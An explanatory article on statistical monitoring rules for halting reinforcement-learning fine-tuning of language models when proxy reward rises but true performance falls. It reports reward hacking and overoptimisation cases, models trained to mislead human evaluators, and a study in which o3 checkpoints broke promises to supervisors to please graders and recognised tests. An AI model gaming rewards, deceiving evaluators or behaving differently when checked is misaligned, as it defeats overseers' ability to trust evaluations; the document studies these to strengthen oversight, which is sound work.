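# Interim monitoring rules for halting fine-tuning when true performance may be falling

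## Why a rising training score can hide falling performance

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is usually a late stage in making a language model. At each step, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a scoring system gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A run takes hundreds or thousands of steps. During the run, engineers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, so they can return to one if the run goes wrong.

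Interim monitoring means evaluating the model at planned points during the run and deciding whether to halt it by a rule fixed in advance. Clinical trials have worked this way for decades, because doctors should not keep giving a treatment once the results show harm. Fine-tuning has a related problem, because the training score is only a proxy for what the team wants and can rise while true performance falls.

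That number is the *proxy reward*, and it usually comes from one of two sources, both described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In the older method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Its prediction then serves as the score. In the newer method, a program scores the answers, for instance by running a unit test or matching the answer against a key. Developers care about *true performance*, meaning how well the model does the job it is for, and they usually estimate it through careful human evaluation. They use a proxy because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and a run can produce far more answers than anyone could read.

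*Overoptimization* is continued training that raises the proxy reward while true performance falls. Lambert separates it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized model does well even on new prompts when the proxy scores them, because the flaw is in the proxy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model in training apologised more and more until the run collapsed.

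One more quantity is needed before the evidence makes sense. *KL divergence* measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. To estimate it, one samples answers from the trained model and averages the difference in log probability:

KL = average of [ log p(answer under the trained model) − log p(answer under the starting model) ]

The KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model is zero when the two behave identically. At a KL divergence of 5, the trained model's typical answers are about 150 times (e⁵) as probable as they were at the start. Researchers often plot KL divergence on the horizontal axis instead of training steps, as a rough measure of how much optimisation the model has undergone.

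### The gold reward model experiment

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported an early case of overoptimisation, detected by human judges. Optimising against a reward model at first produced summaries that people preferred, then worse ones, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Nobody could map the effect in detail, because measuring human preference at each level of optimisation takes a great many comparisons.

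In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human judgements by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they fine-tuned language models against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

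For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with a two-parameter curve:

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The starting model scores zero by definition, and one unit of R is one standard deviation of the gold score. The peak follows from a line of calculus. The slope of the curve is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the best place to stop is

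d* = exp(a/b − 1)

The second derivative, −b/d, is negative, so this is a maximum. Substituting d* into the formula gives a peak score of b × d*. The score returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e (about 2.7) times the distance to the peak.

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, values chosen for easy arithmetic, then a/b = 3 and the peak is at d* = e² ≈ 7.39.

| d | KL divergence | Gold score R(d) | Share of the peak gain |
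|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 | 62% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 | 87% |
| 7.39 | 55 | 1.48 | 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.39 | 94% |
| 15 | 225 | 0.88 | 59% |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 625 | −1.09 | below the starting model |

The curve is flat near its peak and steep well past it. A model at c times the peak distance keeps a share c(1 − log c) of the peak gain, whatever a and b are. Gao and colleagues also observed that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when nothing restrains it, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that goes 25% past its best step has therefore lost only about 3% of its peak gain, while a run that takes twice as many steps as it needed to reach the peak has lost about 39%. Just after the peak, a human evaluation has almost no decline to detect, and missing it does little harm.

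A developer probably could not fit the curve in advance and stop at d* with any precision. The peak depends exponentially on a/b, so small errors in the constants cause large errors in the stopping point. In the example, raising b from 0.20 to 0.25 lowers the best KL divergence from 55 to 16. Estimating the constants for a new task would also require the measurements that the developer hoped to avoid.

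In these experiments, a stayed nearly the same for reward models of every size, but b shrank as the reward model grew, so with larger reward models the gold score peaked at a higher KL divergence and then fell more slowly. More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both sizes of language model that Gao and colleagues trained, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Many developers subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. In this set-up, the penalty made the gold score level off earlier, an effect the paper compares to early stopping, but did not improve the score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

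The experiment has two limits that carry over to anything built on it. The formula cannot be right close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The gold model is also still a model, so the experiment leaves out a second gap, between human labels and what people intended. That gap arises because labellers can prefer answers that only look good. The curve is best read as a simulated result that shows the general shape of the problem.

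### The same failure in recent training runs

The problem persists with newer methods. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports on a search agent, a small language model that answers questions by querying a search tool. A program computed its reward as a weighted sum of five terms: one for the correctness of the answer, one for grounding it in the retrieved text, and penalties for heavy tool use, repeated queries and malformed calls. Around step 500, exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training reward was about 0.50 and the grounding measure about 88%, but exact-match accuracy had fallen by about a quarter, to 19.9%. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run was healthy.

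This happened because each reward term added to the score independently. The agent could earn points for looking like a careful researcher even when its answer was wrong, and looking careful was easier than being right. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with answers running past the length limit. Verma's team doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The fix was to multiply the behavioural terms by a factor that is close to zero when the answer is wrong. The performance figures are rounded averages from a single run, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the mechanism is clear. The run also shows that replacing a learned reward model with a program does not rule out this problem.

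In a second case, on legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 (42 correct) to 0.333 (28 correct). That test is small, but a comparison of the original and fully trained models on 320 examples is much harder to attribute to chance: 141 questions went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Meanwhile, the answers grew by 86 words on average and filled up with citations and legal phrasing. The early decline came at a KL divergence below 0.01, where the worked example above has barely moved from its starting point. Some developers log KL divergence per token and others per whole answer, so the two figures may not be comparable. That alone is a reason for caution about stopping a run at a fixed KL divergence.

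A rise followed by a fall is also only one possible pattern for true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy can be harmless. For example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gets every ranking right even though its scores are wrong. The paper also cites theoretical work in which true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A halting rule should therefore check for a decline from the start of training, and it should not treat the first dip as proof that the best performance has passed.

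The point at which true performance starts to fall can vary between runs, even within one set-up. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. In each case the proxy was a grader about as strong as the model in training, and a stronger model stood in for the human expert. Training against the proxy raised the expert's score at first but overoptimized within a few hundred steps. The timing depended heavily on the run and varied a good deal even between runs with identical data and different random seeds, so the stopping step from one run is a weak guide to the next.

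Medicine learned this lesson at a higher price, in the heart-drug trial CAST, where the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats and deaths rose.

### What retraining the reward model fixes

In iterated training, developers try to correct the reward model as it becomes a less reliable proxy for true performance. They pause the run, collect new preferences on the model's current answers, retrain the reward model and resume. The new reward model's training data includes the kind of answer that the old one misjudged.

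Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting a run into k equal rounds. If a and b stay constant from round to round and the distances add up, their curve implies that the split adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. The same calculus then puts the peak at k × d*, with a peak gain k times as large, so four rounds would quadruple both. Gao and colleagues did not expect this to hold for large k, and they did not test the assumptions.

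Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again with a gold reward model as the judge. All the models were small, with 410 million parameters for the language model and 70 or 160 million for the proxy reward models. Over four rounds, the proxies came much closer to the gold model. First-round language models fell below their starting score once the KL divergence passed about 200, while models from later rounds stayed above the starting score. Pooling the preference data from every round and restarting the language model from its original checkpoint each time worked best. But the gains flattened after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every design they tried.

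Wolf and colleagues' most important finding for a halting rule is that an overoptimized model did not recover when they carried it into later rounds instead of restarting. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with newly trained reward models. Blending its weights with those of earlier models helped on average but failed in the worst cases. Ye and Benton found the same difficulty in larger models. A better reward in the next round does not reliably undo the damage, so monitoring should catch a decline before the model is trained further.

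Collecting more preference data is unlikely to make the checks unnecessary, because the returns seem to grow too slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves, in a simplified model of the problem, that the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It also reports a close fit in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises that square root by about 40%. The tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model without updating its weights, so the law still needs checking in real training runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a high reward-model score is not enough and that the final system needs held-out human judgments. If those judgments are collected only at the end, money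 may already have been spent on training that lowered performance.

### Two errors, and the parts of a plan

A rule that uses such judgments to decide when to halt a run can be wrong in two ways: it can halt a run whose true performance has not fallen (a *false alarm*), or it can let a run continue while true performance falls (a *missed decline*).

The *false alarm rate* is the probability that the rule halts a run at any of its checks when true performance is not falling. It covers the whole run because each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. *Power* is the probability that the rule detects a decline of a stated size. The size must be stated because no practical evaluation will catch the 3% loss just past the peak, while most should catch a model that has lost half its gain. *Detection delay* is the amount of training between the start of a decline and the halt.

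With a fixed number of human judgments, a rule that halts sooner catches more declines but also stops more healthy runs. Verma found that training curves trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so a few bad steps on a dashboard are not a good reason to stop a run. A false alarm wastes time and may deprive the developer of a better model, though a saved checkpoint lets the team resume if a second check finds the run healthy. A missed decline wastes all the computation since the peak, and more if the team builds the next stage on the damaged model. Which error is worse depends on the run, and someone has to decide before it starts.

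A monitoring plan has four parts: a measure of true performance, a schedule of checks, a boundary that triggers a halt when crossed, and a person with the authority to halt. No published study appears to have run a full plan like this, as a clinical trial would, on a frontier model. Ye and Benton came fairly close on a small scale. In one version of their method, they checked the expert's score on about 100 fresh samples every 50 steps. If the score had dropped by at least a standard deviation since the last checkpoint, they stopped and rebuilt the grader.

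The rule is sensible, but it can miss a gradual decline because it compares each checkpoint only with the previous one. A model that loses half a standard deviation at every check passes every time, however far its performance falls. Comparing each checkpoint with one fixed earlier model, the *reference checkpoint*, fixes this. Another problem is that we can't tell from the one-standard-deviation threshold alone how often the rule would halt a healthy run. Ye and Benton also had the authority to stop their own experiment whenever they liked, whereas on a commercial run the people reading the results may be the ones who promised to finish it by a certain date.

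## What people should judge at each checkpoint

A team should design the measure of true performance first, because the schedule, the boundary and the authority to halt all depend on it. At each check, people read and judge answers from the current checkpoint. The hard part is keeping judgments comparable between the first week of a run and the third.

### Ratings or side-by-side comparisons

Evaluators can rate each answer alone, or they can compare the current checkpoint's answer with the reference checkpoint's answer to the same prompt and pick the better one. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same machine translations in three ways. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between translators for English to German was 0.23 when they marked errors in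 one translation at a time, 0.36 when they marked errors in two side by side, and 0.24 when they only picked the better of two. By the paper's estimate, picking the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, though it was worse at catching subtle differences.

So asking evaluators simply to pick the better of two answers barely improves agreement. A better argument for doing so is that evaluators change with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to check facts in answers from Google's Gemini model, and the workers' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained practice. If that happens during a training run, evaluators will catch more errors at later checks, and an unchanged model will seem to get worse. In a side-by-side comparison, evaluators become stricter with both answers, so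 much of the effect cancels out.

A comparison of two answers can't show whether either is good. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found a related trade-off in AI judges of translation, which mostly ranked systems better when they saw two translations together but missed more errors. A reasonable compromise is to base the halting rule on comparisons and also ask one absolute question about each answer, such as whether it is correct.

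### Prompts, evaluators and time

The training data must not include the prompts or close paraphrases of them. The engineers tuning the run should not see the prompts either, because they will otherwise fix only the problems the last check found. Both checkpoints should answer the same prompts, and each check should draw new ones from a sealed pool so that no evaluator sees a question twice and remembers the answer.

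Prompts should also be as incomplete as real requests. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations turned their own work into test tasks for AI models. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed context from the prompts, cutting them to 42% of their original length. A check that uses only fully specified prompts will probably overstate how well the model does in use.

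Whether to hire experts or ordinary users depends on what makes an answer good. Users can best judge whether an explanation is clear or a story is enjoyable, but most can't tell whether a tax calculation is right. In 2025, a flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's own checks partly because users approved of it. But experts are slow. In GDPval, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work for the first time, which cost about $86 in wages, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

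Evaluators in a hurry judge how an answer looks rather than whether it is correct, so the time limit should be long enough for them to read the answer and verify it by running the code or opening the cited source. The limit should also stay the same throughout the run, because checks made under different limits can't be compared.

### Blinding

Evaluators should not know which answer comes from the newer checkpoint. The medical evidence for this is strongest for subjective outcomes. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) reports that when assessors knew who had received the treatment, trials with subjective yes-or-no outcomes exaggerated its effect, with odds ratios about 0.64 times those of blinded trials. In analyses that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, there was no such difference. The 0.64 figure is based on a single study, and *The impact of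 blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) describes the wider evidence as inconsistent. Blinding is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and most judgments of an answer's quality are subjective.

Hiding style is much harder than removing labels and shuffling the order. Patwardhan and colleagues scrubbed model names from filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The problem is worse within a single run, because an overoptimized model's new habits, such as the apologies and legal citations in the earlier cases, are the symptoms evaluators are looking for, so nobody should edit them out. A team can at least ask evaluators to guess which answers were newer. If they guess right much more than half the time, either the blinding has failed or the quality has visibly changed, and the team should investigate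 which.

### Counting serious failures separately

The average score can rise even as the worst answers become more common. Suppose evaluators score 200 answers from 1 to 5, and three answers that would have scored 4 now score 1 because they are dangerous. The mean falls by only 0.045, and slightly better prose in the other answers will offset that drop.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to grade the severity of GPT-5's losses to human professionals. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covers things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A win rate counts such an answer the same as a clumsy slide. A monitoring plan should define serious failures before the run starts and have a second person confirm each one. Because these failures will be few, their sample sizes need to be considered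 separately, but one confirmed catastrophic failure can justify a pause to investigate even if the average looks fine.

### Choosing the reference checkpoint

The team should fix the reference model before the run because anyone who picks it after seeing results can usually find an earlier model that the current one beats. Comparing against the same reference at every check also lets the team calculate a false alarm rate for the whole run.

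Comparing each checkpoint with the starting model is a poor way to detect overoptimization, because a checkpoint loses only after the entire gain from training is gone. The comparison is still useful for showing when training has done net harm, and the starting model is available from the first day.

Comparing each checkpoint with the last approved one catches sudden drops but, like Ye and Benton's rule, lets small losses add up. Trial statisticians call this biocreep. *A victim of its own progress* (2026) describes how it happens with drugs. One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, a later trial shows the same for C against B, and nobody notices how much worse C is than A. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020) illustrates this with a chain of four treatments, the last of which is 40% less effective than the original standard of care.

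Using the best checkpoint so far as the reference gives the earliest warning, but its high score is partly luck. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points. On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high, and a sixth checkpoint that is just as good will look like a decline. To avoid this, evaluators should judge new answers from the reference at every check instead of relying on its old score. Even then, the reference changes whenever a new checkpoint scores highest, which complicates the error rates.

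A workable compromise is to keep the starting model as a floor and add a second reference, chosen by a rule written in advance and then fixed for the rest of the run. For example, the rule could choose the first checkpoint that beats the starting model by a stated margin. The drawback is that a model that climbs well above the second reference and then falls back to just above it will still pass.

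### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

All of this assumes that evaluators make mistakes at a steady rate, but that rate may change during fine-tuning because training can reward whatever makes the model's errors hard to see.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of that task and one on general chat preferences. For programming, they based the reward on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. On 250 questions per task, 35 freelancers judged the story answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing which answers came from the trained model. They had three minutes for each story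 question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

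Correctness barely changed. The trained story model became better at inventing or cherry-picking evidence, and the trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests people tend to write. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540) but made more mistakes.

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions no longer had enough text to settle the answer. The reward model never saw the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it learns to sound convincing. When they gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from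 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only the version with the general reward model, and they did not rerun the human study.

Their critique badly weakens the claim that ordinary training produces this effect, and the effect sizes in the table are probably too large for a well-built run. But the finding that matters for monitoring still holds. Human evaluators' error rates rose by 7 to 16 points between two versions of the same model, and the evaluators had no way of noticing. The critique also suggests that trouble is more likely in runs where whatever supplies the reward can't check the answer.

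In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on simulated customers' immediate ratings, and satisfaction rose while the customers' true utility fell. In a study with 200 people, customers rated one such chatbot 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding whether to buy, but 2.65 after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. The chatbot could see the product details all along, so missing information, which may explain the story answers, does not explain its bad advice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that satisfaction and misleading language rose together, with top ratings passing 80% after training.

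Automatic checkers have the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs and models that grade answers, cites one that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. A checker's error rate measured at the start of a run may therefore be far too low by the end. A better checker helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reference panel unanimously rejected 15–21% of the points that a strong checker newly credited on medical tasks, but that share did not grow during training.

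### A five-point fall that looks like no change

Suppose the reference checkpoint gets 700 of 1,000 answers right, and evaluators approve 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. They then approve 630 + 90 = 720 answers.

At a later check the model gets 650 right. Evaluators still approve 90% of those, which is 585. But the wrong answers have become more convincing, and evaluators now approve 135 of the 350, or about 39%. Total approvals are again 720. Accuracy has fallen by five percentage points, the approval rate hasn't changed, and the evaluators' overall error rate has risen only from 16% to 20%.

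The general rule is short. Let p be the original accuracy, δ the fall, s the share of right answers that evaluators approve and f the share of wrong answers they approve. The fall disappears from view when f rises by

δ(s − f) / (1 − p + δ)

In this example, f would have to rise by 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.35, or about 8.6 points, to offset the fall in accuracy. That is less than half the smallest rise in the bottom row of the table above. If f rose by 18 points, as it did for programs, approval would go up by about three points while accuracy fell by five. The danger is greatest on hard tasks, because the denominator is the share of wrong answers after the fall, and the larger it is, the less f has to rise. If a model's accuracy dropped from 95% to 90%, f would have to rise by 30 points.

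Collecting more judgments would not help, because it would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. Comparing answers side by side doesn't help either, because only one of the two answers comes from the model that has learned to be more convincing.

### When the model recognises the check

A second problem, which would remain even if evaluators never made a mistake, is that the model may answer differently when it is being evaluated. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted.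 They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The tendency to side with the grader also trended upward on average across 14 coding tests, even on matters as neutral as coding style, though its strength varied by test.

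Human evaluators are graders too, so a model that can tell a prompt belongs to an interim check may answer it better than it would in ordinary use, and the gap may widen as training goes on. Evaluators can't correct for this by being careful, because the answers they see really are good. How much this would distort a human check is unknown, because the experiment planted its beliefs artificially and used checkpoints that had not been through safety training. However, Højmark and colleagues show hand-picked transcripts in which models identified the set-up as a test and chose the option they expected graders to like.

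A check should therefore look like ordinary use, with the same system prompt, tools and formatting, and with prompts from real users who have agreed to it. Evaluators can also judge a sample of the checkpoint's answers to staff during their normal work. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team recommends auditing checkpoints for grader-seeking during training. Their method needs at least two extra fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, so it probably suits occasional audits better than every check.

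### Remedies for misled evaluators

One remedy is to mix in tasks whose answers the team already knows. These show how often evaluators approve right and wrong answers at that check, and the team can then correct the approval rate A:

estimated accuracy = (A − f) / (s − f)

With the later values from the example, this gives (0.72 − 0.386) / (0.90 − 0.386) = 0.65, which is correct. Using the old value of f gives 0.70, which hides the fall again. However, the correction is noisy. If 200 known tasks yield 70 wrong answers, the standard error of f is about 6 points. That alone adds an error of about 4 points to the accuracy estimate, nearly as large as the fall.

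The correction also assumes that evaluators are fooled as often on known tasks as on real ones. That is doubtful when training could reward correctness on the known tasks directly. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on true correctness misled people far less often, so evaluators could stay accurate on the known tasks while getting worse on the real ones.

Slipping in answers from a model known to be weaker tests whether evaluators can detect a drop in quality. If they don't rate those answers lower, their finding of "no change" isn't evidence that performance has held steady. European regulators suggest adding a placebo group to drug trials, where possible, for a similar reason. *Through the looking glass* (2011) warns that a trial meant to show a new drug is no worse than an old one can succeed simply because it can't tell good treatments from bad. Passing the weaker-model test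 is only a minimum, because an overoptimized model's mistakes may be harder to spot than a weak model's.

Giving evaluators sources helps somewhat. Jain and colleagues tested this on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Workers were right 69.3% of the time on their own and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence. Workers who also saw its reasoning and verdict tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Once the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than they were alone. An aid that works at the first checkpoint may therefore need retesting at later ones. Tools also have limits. Wen's students could run the programs they were judging, but their approval of wrong ones still rose by 18 points.

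Delayed verification is the most direct remedy. At each check, the team draws a random sample of answers, including ones that evaluators rejected, and either gives them to experts with no time limit or waits to see the actual outcomes. In the shopping study, ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point once buyers knew the outcome, while ratings of one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome went from 3.69 to 3.71. A widening gap between quick and delayed judgments is therefore a warning, even if the quick ones are still favorable. The drawback is that the experts' results may arrive one or two checks late, so the team has to keep every checkpoint until they do.

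## How many judgments to buy and how often to check

Before the run starts, the team has to decide how small a fall in true performance it wants to catch. The number of comparisons, the price of a check and the gap between checks all depend on that choice.

### The size of one check

Suppose evaluators compare the current checkpoint with the reference on n prompts. If the two are equally good, the current checkpoint's true win rate is 50%, and the observed rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The team halts if the observed rate falls more than z_α standard errors below 50%. Setting z_α to 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm at that check, and 2.326 gives 1%.

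Now suppose the true win rate has dropped by δ, so that observed rates scatter around 50% − δ instead. To catch the drop 80% of the time, the line has to sit at least 0.842 standard errors above the new centre (call this number z_β). The smallest fall the check can reliably catch therefore spans both distances:

δ = (z_α + z_β) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = (z_α + z_β)² / (4δ²)

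Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 620 comparisons at a 5% error rate and about 1,000 at 1%. Detecting a fall to 48% takes about 3,900 at 5%. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many.

| Comparisons | Smallest fall caught, 5% error rate | Smallest fall caught, 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
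| 250 | 7.9 points | 10.0 points |
| 500 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 4,000 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The *example run* has five checks, each with 1,000 blind comparisons against the same fixed reference checkpoint. Each check has a standard error of about 1.6 points and will catch a fall to 45% four times out of five, even at a 1% false alarm rate. With five checks at that rate, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 5%.

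The formula assumes that comparisons are independent. If ten evaluators all judge the same 100 prompts, the team gets 1,000 judgments but far less information than 1,000 independent ones would provide, because a prompt that happens to favour the reference affects all ten of its judgments. When m people judge each prompt and their verdicts have a correlation of ρ, n judgments are worth n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, 1,000 judgments are worth about 270 independent ones.

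Prompts on similar subjects cause the same problem. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the nine score gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 exam questions. Four were too small to detect reliably with that many questions, and six were too small after allowing for the similarity of questions within a subject.

Detecting serious failures takes much larger samples. If 1,000 answers contain none, the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If the rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, 1,000 answers will contain about ten failures instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting that doubling with 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate takes about 3,700 answers from each checkpoint. A team that waits for a statistically significant rise in rare failures will usually act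 too late.

### Scoring both models on the same prompts

A side-by-side comparison already gives both models the same prompt. Grading each answer separately, for example as correct or incorrect, can also benefit from shared prompts, but only if the analysis pairs the two models' grades on each prompt.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, show how to do this for models that have been compressed to make them cheaper to run. Their test ignores every prompt on which both models are right or both are wrong, and counts the *flips*, where only one is right. If the models are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so the test measures how likely a fair coin would be to land so unevenly. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test.

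Suppose the reference gets 700 of 1,000 prompts right and the current checkpoint gets 676. The checkpoint has lost 62 prompts that the reference got right and gained 38 that the reference got wrong. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least 62 of these 100 changes would be losses about 1% of the time, so this is decent evidence of a decline. If the team ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as independent, it would calculate a 12% probability of a fall this large by chance.

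The sample size now depends on how often answers flip:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (share of prompts that flip) / δ²

With a flip rate of 10%, detecting a five-point fall in accuracy at a 5% error rate takes about 250 prompts if both models answer the same ones. If each model answered a separate set and was right about half the time, it would take about 1,240 prompts per model. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired test.

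On about 25,000 benchmark questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.79 points in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a p-value of about 0.00002. On about 20,000 questions, they detected a drop of 0.29 points in a compressed 70-billion-parameter model, though less decisively (p = 0.025). Rerunning the uncompressed 8B model, or changing only the hardware or software that served it, flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers, but the test correctly detected no drop.

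The savings are probably smaller for fine-tuning than for compression, because a compressed model is a near-copy of the original. In the legal-reasoning run described earlier, 145 of 320 answers (45%) flipped between the original and the fully trained model. Two unrelated models that are each right half the time would disagree on 50%. A team should measure the flip rate at the first check and expect it to rise.

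Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping prompts that are unlikely to flip. They ran the 8B model ten times with some randomness and removed the prompts whose score never changed. This nearly halved the test set while keeping 86–89% of the flips. I am wary of using this method to monitor for overoptimization, which may break answers that the reference model always got right.

Misusing a sample-size calculator can also lead a team to buy about half the judgments it needs. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, Kotawala calculates that a two-sided test needs 1,028 prompts. Three of five common formulas and tools give 515 if the user applies the standard correction for pairing to their output, because that output accounts for only one model's variance.

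### Adding an AI judge

An AI judge can compare thousands of answers for very little money, but its verdicts may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* uses human judgments on a random sample to remove that bias. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons between translation systems. For win rates, the formula is:

estimate = H + λ (J_rest − J_sample)

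H is the human win rate on the sample, J_sample is the judge's win rate on the same comparisons, and J_rest is its win rate on all the others. The weight λ controls how much the judge counts. Suppose humans give the current checkpoint a win rate of 47% on 300 comparisons, and the judge gives it 54% on those and 55% on 3,000 more. With λ = 1/3, the estimate is 47.3%. The judge's favourable bias cancels out, leaving a small correction for a sample that happened to be slightly harder than the rest.

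If L is the number of comparisons that humans judged and U the number that only the judge saw, the best weight is

λ* = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(judge)]

When U is much larger than L, using a judge saves roughly a fraction ρ² of the human judgments, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives the same limit, stating that a study that would need n human reviews without a judge needs at least n(1 − ρ²) with one, however many answers the judge scores. With ρ² = 0.7, a study that needed 200 reviews could manage with 65 by adding judge scores for 2,000 answers, or with 100 by adding scores for 400.

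Judges of open-ended answers are rarely that good. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences 68.34% of the time on chatbot comparisons. If there were no ties and both sides won equally often, that agreement would mean a correlation ρ of about 0.37 and a ρ² of about 0.13. Each check in the example run would still need about 865 human comparisons instead of 1,000. Setting λ to 1, which seems the natural choice, would raise the number needed for the same precision to about 1,270.

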